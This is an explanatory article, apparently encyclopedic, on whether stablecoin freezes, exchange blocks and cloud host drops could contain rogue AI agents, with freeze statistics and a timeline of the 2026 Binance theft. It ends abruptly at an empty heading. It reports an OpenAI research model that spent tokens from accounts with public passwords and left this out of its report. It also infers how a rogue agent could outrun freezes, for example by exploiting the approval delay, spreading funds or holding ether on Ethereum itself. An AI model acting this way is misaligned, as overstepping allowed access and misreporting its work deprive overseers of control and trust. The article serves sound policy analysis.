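# Voluntary cut-offs by stablecoin issuers, crypto exchanges and cloud hosts, and their use against rogue AI agents

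## What private cut-offs are and why they are proposed against rogue AI agents

A private cut-off is a company's refusal to keep serving a customer or account. A stablecoin issuer can freeze its coins, a crypto exchange can reject a deposit, and a cloud host can shut down a customer's machines. Companies have done these things to thieves, people under sanctions and websites they did not want to host. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers asked whether similar refusals could work against an AI system that had escaped human control. The reasoning is that software has to run on somebody's computers, and an AI agent with no owner to pay its bills has to pay them itself, so it depends on companies that can refuse to serve it.

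### Rogue agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words and works towards it by planning and using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A rogue AI agent is one that acts, makes payments and runs on computers without being controlled by its developer or any responsible operator.

Other sources define these agents differently. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) uses "rogue AI" for any system that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals, regardless of who owns the computers it runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down, either because someone deployed them to persist or because an ordinary service agent escaped and copied itself.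 The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" much more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under the definition used here, a rogue agent could be as small as a single program running on one rented server and paying its own bills.

Newspapers use the word "rogue" even more loosely. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was assigned to get a crypto trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network. Running the app there required fees, and the model had neither funds nor permission to spend any. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 accounts whose passwords were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them. It left this out of its final report. This happened on June 26, 2026, and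 OpenAI discovered it during an audit on September 25. The tokens had little real-world value, and an internal model on an assigned task does not fit the definition above. Still, the case illustrates the need for money that cut-offs are supposed to exploit, since the agent couldn't fund its task and looked for someone else's money to use.

### Money without a bank, computers without an owner

Ordinary money mostly sits in banks, which, as Marino and Juels point out, gives banks and the governments that oversee them a point of control. A bank must know who its customers are, and it can halt a payment or freeze an account. Cryptocurrency replaces the bank with a blockchain, a ledger of who owns what, with copies on many computers. Those computers follow a common procedure to agree on each new entry, and once they agree, nobody can in practice erase the entry or reverse the payment.

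An address is a public account identifier on a blockchain. It carries no name, and anyone can generate as many addresses as they like. A wallet is the software or device that uses secret keys to control one or more addresses. A key is only data, so a program can use one as well as a person can.

Some cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether, are unfreezable assets, meaning they have no issuing company that could freeze anyone's holdings. Their prices also swing, which makes them awkward for paying bills. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and the company that issues it holds reserves to back it. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each exists as a program on a blockchain, and the issuer keeps special powers over that program.

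Stablecoins matter here because developers are building agents' payment systems around them. Allen and colleagues found that x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically, and similar protocols run overwhelmingly on stablecoins because they give agents a predictable unit of account. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) described Circle and the payments company Stripe competing to serve a market that was still young. The predominance of stablecoins therefore reflects how engineers have designed these systems more than how much money flows through them.

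A crypto exchange swaps cryptocurrencies for one another and for ordinary money. Many exchanges also keep customers' coins for them, in which case the exchange controls the keys and the customer has only a balance on the exchange's books. A cloud host rents out computers in its data centres over the internet. The customer opens an account, provides a payment method and starts up machines remotely.

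### Freeze, block and drop

A stablecoin issuer freezes an address by adding it to a blacklist in the token's program. The holder still has the keys, and the ledger still shows the balance, but every attempt to send the tokens from that address fails. The holder can still send ether or another company's stablecoin from the same address, and can keep using other addresses until the issuer blacklists them too.

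A block is an exchange's refusal to accept, trade or release funds linked to a flagged address. It stops the holder from trading coins for other coins or ordinary money at that exchange, and from withdrawing funds the exchange already holds. The holder can still move coins between addresses the exchange does not control, and the block does not bind other exchanges.

A drop is when a hosting, network or computing company ends a customer's service. When a cloud host drops a customer, the customer's programs on the host's machines stop. The customer keeps its money and any copies of the programs on other companies' machines.

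Against an AI agent, then, only a drop by its host would halt anything at once. A freeze or a block would work by way of the agent's bills, and an agent that had paid a month's rent in advance could carry on for the month. (This is an inference from how the tools work. Nobody in the works cited here reports having tried them on a rogue agent.)

Voluntary cut-offs differ from sanctions, seizures and laws in who makes the decision, but they are easily confused, partly because the same technical control can carry out all of them. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests, and such a freeze stops the tokens as effectively as one the company chose to make. Under sanctions, a government names a person or organisation, and the law then forbids firms within its reach to deal with them. In a seizure, a court or authorised agency takes control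 of particular property, which may end up with a new owner, whereas a freeze alone does not transfer the tokens to anyone. Legislation sets a general rule for every firm it covers, usually in advance.

A private cut-off needs none of these. The company relies on its own contracts, policies and technical controls, and scholars call this kind of rule-making private ordering. A cut-off is voluntary if no law or court order requires it, even if someone informally asked for it. It is harder to say how free the company's choice is when the request comes from a government.

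### Why turn to companies at all

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the most obvious way for the state to stop a runaway AI system, which is to cut its electricity. It considers a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, the case in which officials would most want a power shutdown, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly carry one out within the law. Even a valid order might fail, because officials might not know where the agent was running, and because data centres have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The report concludes that if private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

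Until recently, Circle's approach was to freeze tokens only after a court order. Weeks and Kharif (2026) observe in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that such an order could come too late to matter. An issuer that does not wait for a court can act quickly. Tether took 30 minutes to freeze more than $1.5 billion during the October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange.

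Governments could build new systems to stop rogue AI agents, but these might take years to develop if they depend on unready technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what states would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, from inspections of data centres to chips that report their own location. Most of the plans they examined rely on at least some technology that is far from ready, and they put self-locating chips in their lowest category, for things that lack a working prototype or a settled design. Stopping one agent is a far smaller undertaking than halting AI development, but much of the appeal of private cut-offs is still that the blacklists, exchange controls and account terminations already exist.

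### How few the companies are

A chokepoint is a service that many users depend on and few firms provide, so one firm's refusal has a large effect. Stablecoins are an example. According to Weeks and Kharif, USDT and USDC together made up 86% of stablecoins in circulation in November 2026. The two companies that issue them can therefore freeze most of the supply.

Cloud computing is less concentrated, but still highly concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX had 3%, and many other firms had 1% or 2% each. The top three had 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

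The big three's share of the cloud market fell only slightly over that year, but the whole market grew from $107 billion to $168 billion a quarter, so the 39% outside the big three now amounts to some $65 billion each quarter. The stablecoin percentages measure tokens in existence, while the cloud percentages measure what businesses spend, and a host that receives a tiny share of that spending may still have more than enough machines for one agent.

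### The containment argument

The fullest case for using such chokepoints is Denton (2025), *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, published on a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views. Denton starts from a familiar idea in AI policy, that computing power is a good point of control because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable (people can be kept from having it) and because few firms supply it. Denton argues that access to money has the same features. If agents come to rely on existing payment systems, withdrawing that access could serve as a de facto "kill switch". Agents could use crypto to avoid banks, but Denton expects them still to need the services that exchange crypto for ordinary money, and expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become chokepoints in their own right.

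Marino and Juels mainly warn that crypto takes control away from banks and governments, but they identify much the same places where some control remains: exchanges, wallets that a company manages for its users, and stablecoin issuers.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the key to containing an AI system is to target the infrastructure it needs to survive and operate. The paper lists data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Money is not on the list, but it is relevant because an agent that owns no data centre must rent space in one.

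None of these authors sets out the whole case for containment by private companies acting on their own. (Denton's suggestions are largely for public rules, such as compulsory registration of wallets that agents control and caps on what they may spend.) Put together from their pieces, the case has five premises:

1. The agent needs money and computing power. It cannot run without machines, and it cannot go on renting machines without funds. Marino and Juels regard the ability to acquire crypto as virtually the same thing as the ability to acquire resources in general, because crypto is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

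2. Both money and computing power pass through few firms. The agent's dollars are tokens that one of a few issuers can freeze, it changes them at one of a few exchanges, and it runs on the machines of one of a few hosts.

3. Those firms can recognise the agent. From among millions of addresses and accounts, they can pick out the ones that belong to it, or someone else can do so and tell them.

4. They can act before it moves. The freeze takes effect while the tokens are still at the address, and the drop comes before the agent has started a copy of itself elsewhere.

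5. The agent cannot replace what it loses. It has no adequate substitute in another company's services, in unfreezable assets, or in money or machines that it steals.

If all five hold, private companies could contain a rogue agent without waiting for a new law or a court.

Containment works only if all the premises hold. An issuer that identifies the right address an hour late freezes an empty account, and a host that drops the agent promptly achieves little if another host accepts it the same afternoon. Containment is therefore a more demanding aim than Denton's, which is to put enough friction in the way of undesired behaviour. Friction can be useful even when some of the premises fail.

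In Gruetzemacher's scheme, containment also doesn't require destroying a system, only removing its capacity to operate freely. Destroying it is a separate step that must come before anyone relaxes the containment. A contained rogue agent with frozen funds and no host would be a program in storage somewhere, unable to pay for a machine to run on.

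## How a stablecoin issuer freezes an address

Freezes are the best documented of the private cut-offs because an issuer has to carry them out on a public ledger. On November 9, 2026, Tether froze five Ethereum addresses that together held about 24.35 million USDT. EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026) reports the time to the minute and the largest balance, about 13.25 million USDT, using only the ledger, which doesn't include a reason for the freeze.

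### The blacklist and its three functions

On Ethereum, USDT is a program that keeps a table of each address's balance. It also keeps a second table, the blacklist, that marks each address "true" or "false". Before each transfer, the program checks the sender's mark and rejects the transfer if the mark is "true".

BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide from a blockchain security company, describes three functions that act on the blacklist. Only the program's owner, Tether, can call them.

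- `addBlackList` sets an address's mark to "true". This is the freeze.
- `removeBlackList` sets the mark back to "false". This lifts the freeze without changing the balance.
- `destroyBlackFunds` sets the balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply of USDT. It fails unless the address is already on the blacklist, so Tether cannot destroy anyone's tokens without freezing them first.

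Each call leaves a public record on the ledger, and none requires the holder's key, so guarding the key does not prevent a freeze. According to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026), businesses that hold stablecoins tend to worry much more about theft and key security than about the issuer.

A freeze can be short. BlockSec's *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026) reports that Tether froze 33.4 million USDT after the theft from Poly Network in August 2021. Tether released the tokens to Poly Network 15 days later, after the attacker had voluntarily returned everything else.

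Tether also issues USDT on Tron, a rival blockchain with lower fees that carries most USDT payments. The Tron version has the same three functions but its own blacklist, so Tether has to freeze an address separately on each chain.

The USDT program checks only that a call to freeze an address comes from its owner's address, which is a multi-signature account. Sources differ on how many people at Tether must approve a freeze, but their descriptions can both be true. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an audit by a blockchain data company, describes "a single key" and no other approval, while BlockSec describes an account that needs several signatures. On Tron, one signer proposes the freeze, and it takes effect only when a second signer confirms it. The proposal is public, so news of a freeze can get out before it takes effect.

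There was also some confusion about whether a frozen address can receive USDT. BlockSec's report on the year 2025 said that it could not, while the company's July 2026 guide says that on Ethereum it can. Bitquery's data settle the matter for both chains: people paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen, and 2,912 addresses received such payments. The payers had no warning, since their wallets showed the payments going through as usual. If a rogue agent were selling services through a frozen USDT address, then, it could go on collecting money that it couldn't spend. (This is an inference, as are the other applications to AI agents below.)

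### Burn and reissue

Tether cannot simply move tokens from a thief's address to a victim's. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told The Block as much when explaining how the company recovers tokens that customers send to the wrong place. Tether has to destroy the old tokens and create new ones, and BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) walks through the steps on Ethereum:

1. Tether freezes the address.
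2. It calls `destroyBlackFunds`, which burns the balance and reduces the total supply.
3. It calls a function named `issue`, which creates new tokens. These go to Tether's own account, because the function has no way to name another recipient.
4. It sends the new tokens to the victim, or to an address that a court or agency has chosen.

If Tether burns tokens and then issues the same number, the total supply is unchanged. But the program doesn't require Tether to issue replacements after a burn, so a burn on the ledger doesn't show that anybody got their money back. Each token is a claim on Tether's reserves, and burning it removes the claim but leaves the reserves in place. Determining who ended up with the value requires evidence from the particular case.

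The British law firm Edmonds Marshall McMahon describes a case in which its client recovered money lost to a romance fraud that began on the dating site Match.com. New tokens went to a government-controlled wallet for the client's benefit, and the firm worked with American lawyers to recover them through civil forfeiture, a court procedure for taking property connected with a crime.

Burning is much slower than freezing. According to BlockSec, a freeze takes minutes to hours from a law enforcement request, without a court order. Before a burn and reissue, Tether usually wants a court order or a victim's claim that Tether has verified itself, partly because it could be liable for destroying an innocent person's tokens. In civil forfeiture cases, a burn and reissue typically takes six to eighteen months. On June 18, 2025, the largest day of burning on record, Tether destroyed just under $196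 million at eight addresses in 24 seconds. Bitquery found that the largest of the eight, with $87.5 million, had been on the blacklist since November 2023.

A freeze alone would stop a rogue agent from using the tokens. The issuer could then burn them and issue replacements to anyone the agent had stolen from.

### Circle's version, and what a freeze leaves alone

Circle's USDC also has a blacklist, but it blocks incoming transfers as well as outgoing ones. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a study by the crypto-compliance company AMLBot, explains that the USDC program checks the sender and recipient of every transfer, and the transfer fails if either is on the list. The program also has a pause function that would stop all USDC transfers, which is too blunt to use against one holder.

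According to AMLBot, Circle does not burn and reissue frozen tokens. The USDC program has a burn function, but AMLBot found few documented cases of Circle using it after a freeze. Frozen USDC generally stays at its address until Circle lifts the restriction. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's USDC terms openly provide for "Blocked Addresses".

Circle has also frozen far less than Tether, as one would expect from a company that for years acted mainly on legal orders. AMLBot counted 372 addresses frozen by Circle, holding $109 million in USDC, and 7,268 frozen by Tether, holding $3.29 billion in USDT. Bitquery's later comparison, which covers only Ethereum, shows a smaller gap, with 808 freezes by Circle and 3,068 by Tether. Circle had reversed 27.6% of its freezes, and Tether 11.3%.

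A freeze by either company affects one token at one address on one blockchain, and leaves the holder's ether and other stablecoins usable. If an agent kept USDT at ten addresses on each of two blockchains, Tether would have to know all twenty addresses and make a separate entry for each to freeze it all.

### How much Tether has frozen

Outsiders can count freezes because each one leaves a public notice. For its report on 2025, BlockSec collected the notices on Ethereum and Tron and counted each address once, even if Tether had blacklisted it twice. It found that Tether had blacklisted 4,163 addresses, which held $1.26 billion. Tether destroyed about $698 million that year, and by the end of December it had released 150 of the addresses, or 3.6%.

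BlockSec sells software that warns customers about risky addresses, so it benefits if freezes look alarming. Its count still seems reliable. Bitquery separately counted 4,166 freezes in 2025, and the two counts differ only by three repeats that BlockSec left out.

The $698 million equals 55.6% of the $1.26 billion, but Tether destroyed less than 55.6% of what it froze that year, because some of the burned tokens had been blacklisted in earlier years, including $87.5 million in 2023. The 3.6% excludes addresses released after the count closed, and an address frozen in December 2025 had at most a few weeks to get off the list before then. Bitquery found that by August 2026 Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had ever frozen, or nearly 12%, some of them after more than a year.

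Three quarters of the value frozen in 2025 was at 275 addresses that each held at least $1 million, while a third of the frozen addresses held nothing. A single case can therefore raise the dollar total sharply. In the first half of 2026, Tether made 2,463 freezes worth $1.66 billion, more money than in all of 2025. About a fifth of that came from one action in April, when Tether froze $344 million at two addresses that the US Treasury linked to Iran's central bank.

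Tether publishes a running total of the funds it has frozen. In April 2026 it reported more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion connected to US authorities, and attributed the total to work with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. An earlier Tether statement gave around $4.2 billion. ForkLog reported a much lower figure from the analytics firm Elliptic, which covers stablecoin issuers generally.

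| Count | What it covers | Up to | Addresses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLBot | USDT on Ethereum and Tron | October 7, 2025 | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| Elliptic, in ForkLog | All issuers, mainly Tether and Circle | End of 2025 | About 5,700 wallets | About $2.5 billion |
| Tether | Freezes from work with law enforcement | April 2026 | Not given | Over $4.4 billion |
| BlockSec | USDT addresses on the blacklist | July 26, 2026 | 9,597 | $5.69 billion |
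| Bitquery | USDT addresses ever frozen | August 12, 2026 | 11,045 | $5.85 billion |

Much of the difference between the five counts comes from their different end dates, since Tether was adding hundreds of addresses a month. All five end before Tether's freezes in the Binance theft of October 2026.

Most of the gap between BlockSec's 9,597 addresses and Bitquery's 11,045 comes from the 1,303 released addresses that Bitquery includes. Without them, Bitquery's total is 9,742. The remaining difference of 145 is about what one would expect from the extra two and a half weeks Bitquery covers, at roughly ten freezes a day.

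The dollar figures are harder to reconcile. Bitquery added up what each address held when it was frozen, including tokens that Tether later burned or released. Subtracting the $1.43 billion that Tether burned and the $751 million at released addresses leaves about $3.7 billion, or at most $4.6 billion with all payments that arrived after the freezes. BlockSec presents its $5.69 billion as the amount now frozen, but that is so close to Bitquery's all-time figure that it probably includes burned tokens too.

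AMLBot's total of 7,268 appears to include every address on the blacklist on the day of the count, although its title suggests that it covers only freezes made from 2023 to 2025. Bitquery counts 6,861 freezes in those three full years, so AMLBot's total must include earlier ones. Elliptic's figure is lower, which may be partly because it counted wallets, and one wallet can control several addresses.

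Tether's own total covers freezes that came out of cooperation with law enforcement, whereas the ledger counts include every blacklisting, whatever the purpose. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that Tether sometimes blacklists an address only to recover tokens that somebody sent there by accident, and they removed such cases from their data.

Tether doesn't publish a reason for each address it freezes, so outsiders often can't tell why it acted. In January 2026 it froze $182 million in a single action. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* links the money to Venezuela's state oil company, while BlockSec counts it as part of an American campaign against Iran. Nobody could search the freeze records for AI agents either, because the entry for an agent's address, if Tether has ever frozen one, would look like all the others.

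### Money that leaves before the freeze

The totals measure what Tether froze. To contain an agent, an issuer would also have to freeze the money before it moved. Money can leave before anyone at Tether acts, or after Tether has proposed a freeze but before the freeze takes effect.

BlockSec examined all 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether carried out on Ethereum and Tron between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 cases, about one in twenty, the holder moved money out after the proposal but before the freeze took effect. These transfers totaled $215.5 million, of which $132.4 million left on Tron and $83.1 million on Ethereum. The median time from the proposal to the first transfer was 77 minutes.

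An earlier AMLBot report put these losses at about $78 million. Tether replied that the delay was real and came from requiring several people to approve a freeze, so that no one can freeze money alone. That is a fair defence for a company with this much power over other people's money. The loss is also modest, at about 4% of the $5.85 billion in Bitquery's count. An AI agent might exploit the delay better than the average holder, because software can react at any hour and in far less than 77 minutes.

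Much more money leaves before anyone proposes a freeze. BlockSec's *Following the Frozen* (2025) found that about 54% of blacklisted addresses had already sent away at least 90% of the funds they had received. This figure appears to rest on 151 addresses that Tether froze between June 13 and June 30, 2025, nine in ten of them on Tron, though BlockSec has since repeated it as if it described the whole blacklist. Those 151 addresses had received $808 million in total, of which Tether froze $86 million.

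Other measures of empty addresses are lower. Wu and colleagues looked only at Ethereum and used a deliberately conservative definition. In their data up to August 2025, at least 7.3% of frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of frozen USDC addresses had dropped to a zero balance by the time the freeze took effect. In Bitquery's data, which include Tron, about 20% of the USDT addresses Tether froze had no balance at the time. Freezing an empty address catches no money, but it isn't necessarily a failure, because it stops the holder from using the address for USDT again.

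Bitquery also tested how much speed matters. For each address, it measured the time from the first incoming payment to the freeze and the share of the money that had left by then.

| Time from first payment to freeze | Share gone, Ethereum | Share gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

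On Ethereum, Tether froze 59 cents of each dollar when it acted within a week, and 12 cents when it took more than six months. On Tron, the figures were 28 cents and less than one cent.

Bitquery overstates the role of speed when it concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on it. Bitquery measures the time to a freeze from when an address first receives money, which may be long before any wrongdoing. An address in ordinary use for two years will have paid out most of what it took in, and all of that counts as money that got away. Bitquery warns that its data include ordinary spending. A few very busy addresses also dominate the overall averages, and the median frozen address on Ethereum had paid out nothing before the freeze. Still, even when the freeze came within a week of the first payment, leaving little time for ordinary spending, a large part of the money was gone. Only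 about a fifth of freezes in 2026 came that early.

Tether later freezes some of the money that escapes. Bitquery traced $629 million that had escaped from quickly frozen addresses to other addresses that Tether later froze. That was 2.4 times as much as Bitquery could trace to all exchanges combined, although it couldn't identify where most of the escaped money went.

Tether has a good record of freezing addresses that governments have listed. Bitquery checked 180 addresses on the US sanctions list and found that Tether had frozen all of them. In *Following the Frozen*, BlockSec looked at 76 Tron addresses named in Israeli seizure orders. Tether froze 17 of them an average of 28 days before the orders were published, and the rest an average of 2.1 days after. Identifying the addresses therefore seems to take longer than freezing them. No one publishes a list of a rogue agent's addresses,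 so someone would have to find them first, and the agent could keep spending in the meantime.

### A standing unit for quick freezes

Tether has a permanent unit for finding such addresses, the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which it set up in 2024 with Tron and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The unit works with police and other agencies on cases such as hacks, scams and terrorist financing. Because it is permanent, the partners don't have to find one another and agree on a procedure during a theft. BlockSec reports that Tether sometimes freezes addresses through the unit before a formal request arrives.

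By October 2025 the unit had frozen more than $300 million. In 2026 Unlock Blockchain reported that the total had passed $450 million and that the unit had worked with agencies in 23 countries. That total is about a tenth of the $4.4 billion Tether claimed in April to have frozen, so Tether evidently froze most of the money without the unit.

The same arrangement could in principle be used against a rogue agent. A developer or victim would report an address, TRM Labs would trace payments from it to other addresses, and Tether would freeze them. There is no reported case of the unit doing this for an AI system, and how much it could freeze would depend on which assets the agent held. In March 2025 the unit froze $9 million connected with the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, less than 1% of the amount stolen. The thieves had taken almost entirely ether, which has no issuer to freeze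 it.

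## What issuer freezes stopped and missed in the Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, roughly four times as much as in any earlier crypto theft. The theft provides the best evidence so far of how quickly issuers can freeze stolen money and how much of it they catch, because several tracing companies followed the funds and recorded many of the freezes to the minute. The thieves also took both stablecoins and coins that no issuer can freeze, so the two can be compared on the same night.

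The money came from Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets an exchange uses for everyday withdrawals. Binance keeps the vast majority of customers' assets offline in cold wallets, according to Associated Press' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). Traina's *Stablecoins saved the day when Binance was exploited for $6.3B* (2026) counts about 17 drained hot wallets, which were spread over ten blockchains according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026).

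Nothing on the ledgers marked these payments as theft. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) explains that on Ethereum the attacker submitted authorizations with valid signatures, which let a Binance wallet run the attacker's code and transfer its assets to the attacker. Other wallets appeared to make ordinary signed transfers. The blockchains processed these payments like any others, and a person had to notice that Binance hadn't intended them.

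### From the first withdrawals to the last freeze

The table gives all times in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York that night. The times of the withdrawals and freezes come mostly from TRM Labs' data, which Novaknown, a small news site, relayed in *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The times of the alarm and the public announcements come from Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026).

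| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Withdrawals begin, and most of the money leaves within about 20 minutes |
| 20:24 | The main sweep, counting back from TRM's time for Tether's freeze |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
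| 21:18 | Circle's chief executive announces a freeze of more than $800 million |
| About 21:25 | Tether's chief executive announces a freeze of more than $1.5 billion |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 22:26 | World Liberty Financial freezes USD1 in the hacked Binance wallet |
| 00:08, October 30 | Arbitrum's Security Council takes about $30 million out of the attacker's wallet |

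Tether's first freeze came 56 minutes after the first withdrawals, 37 minutes after the main sweep and 23 minutes after Monahan's message. The 23 minutes are the fairest measure of Tether's own speed. On this timeline, the alarm took 33 minutes to reach Tether, longer than Tether took to act on it.

Chainalysis gives slightly different times. It says the money started to leave at about 20:20, which is close to TRM's time for the main sweep but 15 minutes after the first withdrawals in the table. It says the freezes had started "by" 21:14, which is compatible with TRM's 21:01. Weeks and Kharif say Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in half an hour, probably counting from Monahan's message. According to TRM's figures, only the first 971.1 million USDT was frozen in that half hour, but the rest must have been frozen by about 21:25, when Tether announced the total.

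TRM's head of policy, Ari Redbord, said the companies blocked about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). TRM's count was $2.7 billion at 00:30, more than four hours after the first withdrawals, so about nine tenths of that total was blocked in the first hour.

### How much of the haul the companies stopped

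The tracing companies TRM and Chainalysis put the theft at $6.36 billion and about $6.4 billion, and Binance put it at $6.34 billion. Part of the difference comes from when each priced the coins. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued the same transfers at $6.36 billion when they happened and $6.23 billion at the next day's prices.

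The frozen totals vary more, because the counts date from different times. The table includes Elliptic's count, as reported in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news report.

| Count | As of | Frozen | Taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | October 29, 23:35 UTC | $2.54 billion | $6.3 billion | 40% |
| TRM Labs | October 30, 00:30 UTC | $2.7 billion | $6.36 billion | 42% |
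| Chainalysis | By October 31 | About $2.8 billion | About $6.4 billion | 44% |
| Binance | October 30 | About $3 billion | $6.34 billion | 47% |
| Binance | November 3 | About $2.85 billion | $6.34 billion | 45% |
| Elliptic | By November 5 | About $2.8 billion | $6.43 billion | 44% |

The companies stopped between 42% and 45% of the money. This range leaves out Binance's first count, which came before the Arbitrum action, and its $3 billion figure, which it later lowered. Early news stories rounded the share up. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026), for example, put the frozen share at roughly half.

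Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that not all the frozen wallets belonged to the hackers, so some of the frozen money may never have been in the thieves' hands. World Liberty Financial's second freeze, for example, covered tokens still in a Binance wallet. Freezing such a wallet makes sense while a thief can still empty it, but including its balance in the total overstates the recovery. Binance later gave a lower figure, perhaps because it had removed such balances.

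Sources disagree more widely about how much Circle froze. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, gives $823 million, while Weeks and Kharif, writing almost four weeks after the theft, give $1.1 billion. The lower figure is right for the night itself. TRM counted 823 million USDC at 21:04 and another 1.56 million afterwards. Adding Tether's 1.77 billion USDT, the Ripple and World Liberty tokens and the $30 million from Arbitrum brings the total to $2.69 billion, which matches TRM's $2.7 billion. With $1.1 billion for Circle, the total would have been almost $3 billion.

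That higher total matches the one Binance reported later on October 30, so Circle may have frozen about $275 million more after TRM finished counting. But Binance then cut its figure to $2.85 billion, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The $1.1 billion could also include USDC in Binance's own wallets. The calculations below use the lower figure.

### Freezable and unfreezable money

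The overall share mixes money the issuers could have frozen with money they had no power over. TRM's figures can roughly separate the two. The freezable tokens known to have escaped a freeze are 325 million USDT that the attacker sold for ether, 60 million USDT that went into the lending platform Aave, 300 million USDT that went into JustLend, a similar platform on Tron, and 48 million RLUSD that the attacker sold before Ripple acted.

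| Stablecoin | First freeze (UTC) | Frozen | Known to have escaped | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 21:01 | $1.77 billion | $685 million | 72% |
| USDC | 21:04 | $825 million | None reported | Nearly all |
| RLUSD | 22:01 | $40.5 million | $48 million | 46% |
| USD1 | 22:10 | $27.8 million | None reported | Nearly all |
| All four | | $2.66 billion | $733 million | 78% |

On these figures, the issuers froze nearly four fifths of the freezable money. The true share may be lower, because Novaknown does not itemize roughly half a billion dollars of the stolen tokens. If all of them were freezable, the share would still be just over two thirds.

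Ripple acted an hour after Tether and caught less than half of the RLUSD. That fits the earlier evidence that less money is left to freeze as time passes, but the USD1 was still there nine minutes later. A late freeze can catch everything if the thief is busy with something else. It is also unclear how far anyone could have stopped the money in the lending platforms. These platforms pool their customers' deposits, so freezing a platform's address would have locked up the tokens of customers who had nothing to do with the theft.

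Almost none of the stolen money in coins that no issuer can freeze was stopped. When TRM made its count, the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. The attacker also took $296 million in XRP, a coin closely associated with Ripple, from Binance in the first four minutes. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not XRP.

The exception involved Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Its Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the network, moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB (Arbitrum's own token) out of the attacker's wallet at 00:08. As Basis Desk explains, it did this without the attacker's private key.

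The council's action went further than a freeze, but it was small. The ether was worth about $20 million at that night's prices, less than 1% of the bitcoin, ether and XRP that the attacker held. And it came three hours and 44 minutes after the main sweep, so it worked only because the attacker had left the coins on Arbitrum all that time. Still, it means that ether isn't equally safe from interference everywhere. Somebody who holds it on a network with such a committee depends on the committee, much as a holder of USDT depends on Tether. A rogue agent could avoid this by keeping its ether on Ethereum itself. (This, too, is an inference.)

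Novaknown concludes that the outcome was better than in earlier thefts because more of the haul from Binance consisted of tokens with an issuer, not because of how the companies responded. The Bybit theft supports this, since that haul was almost all ether and companies froze only about 3% of it. But a haul full of stablecoins helps only if the issuers freeze them before the thief sells them, and on October 29 the thief was already selling.

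### The price of getting out

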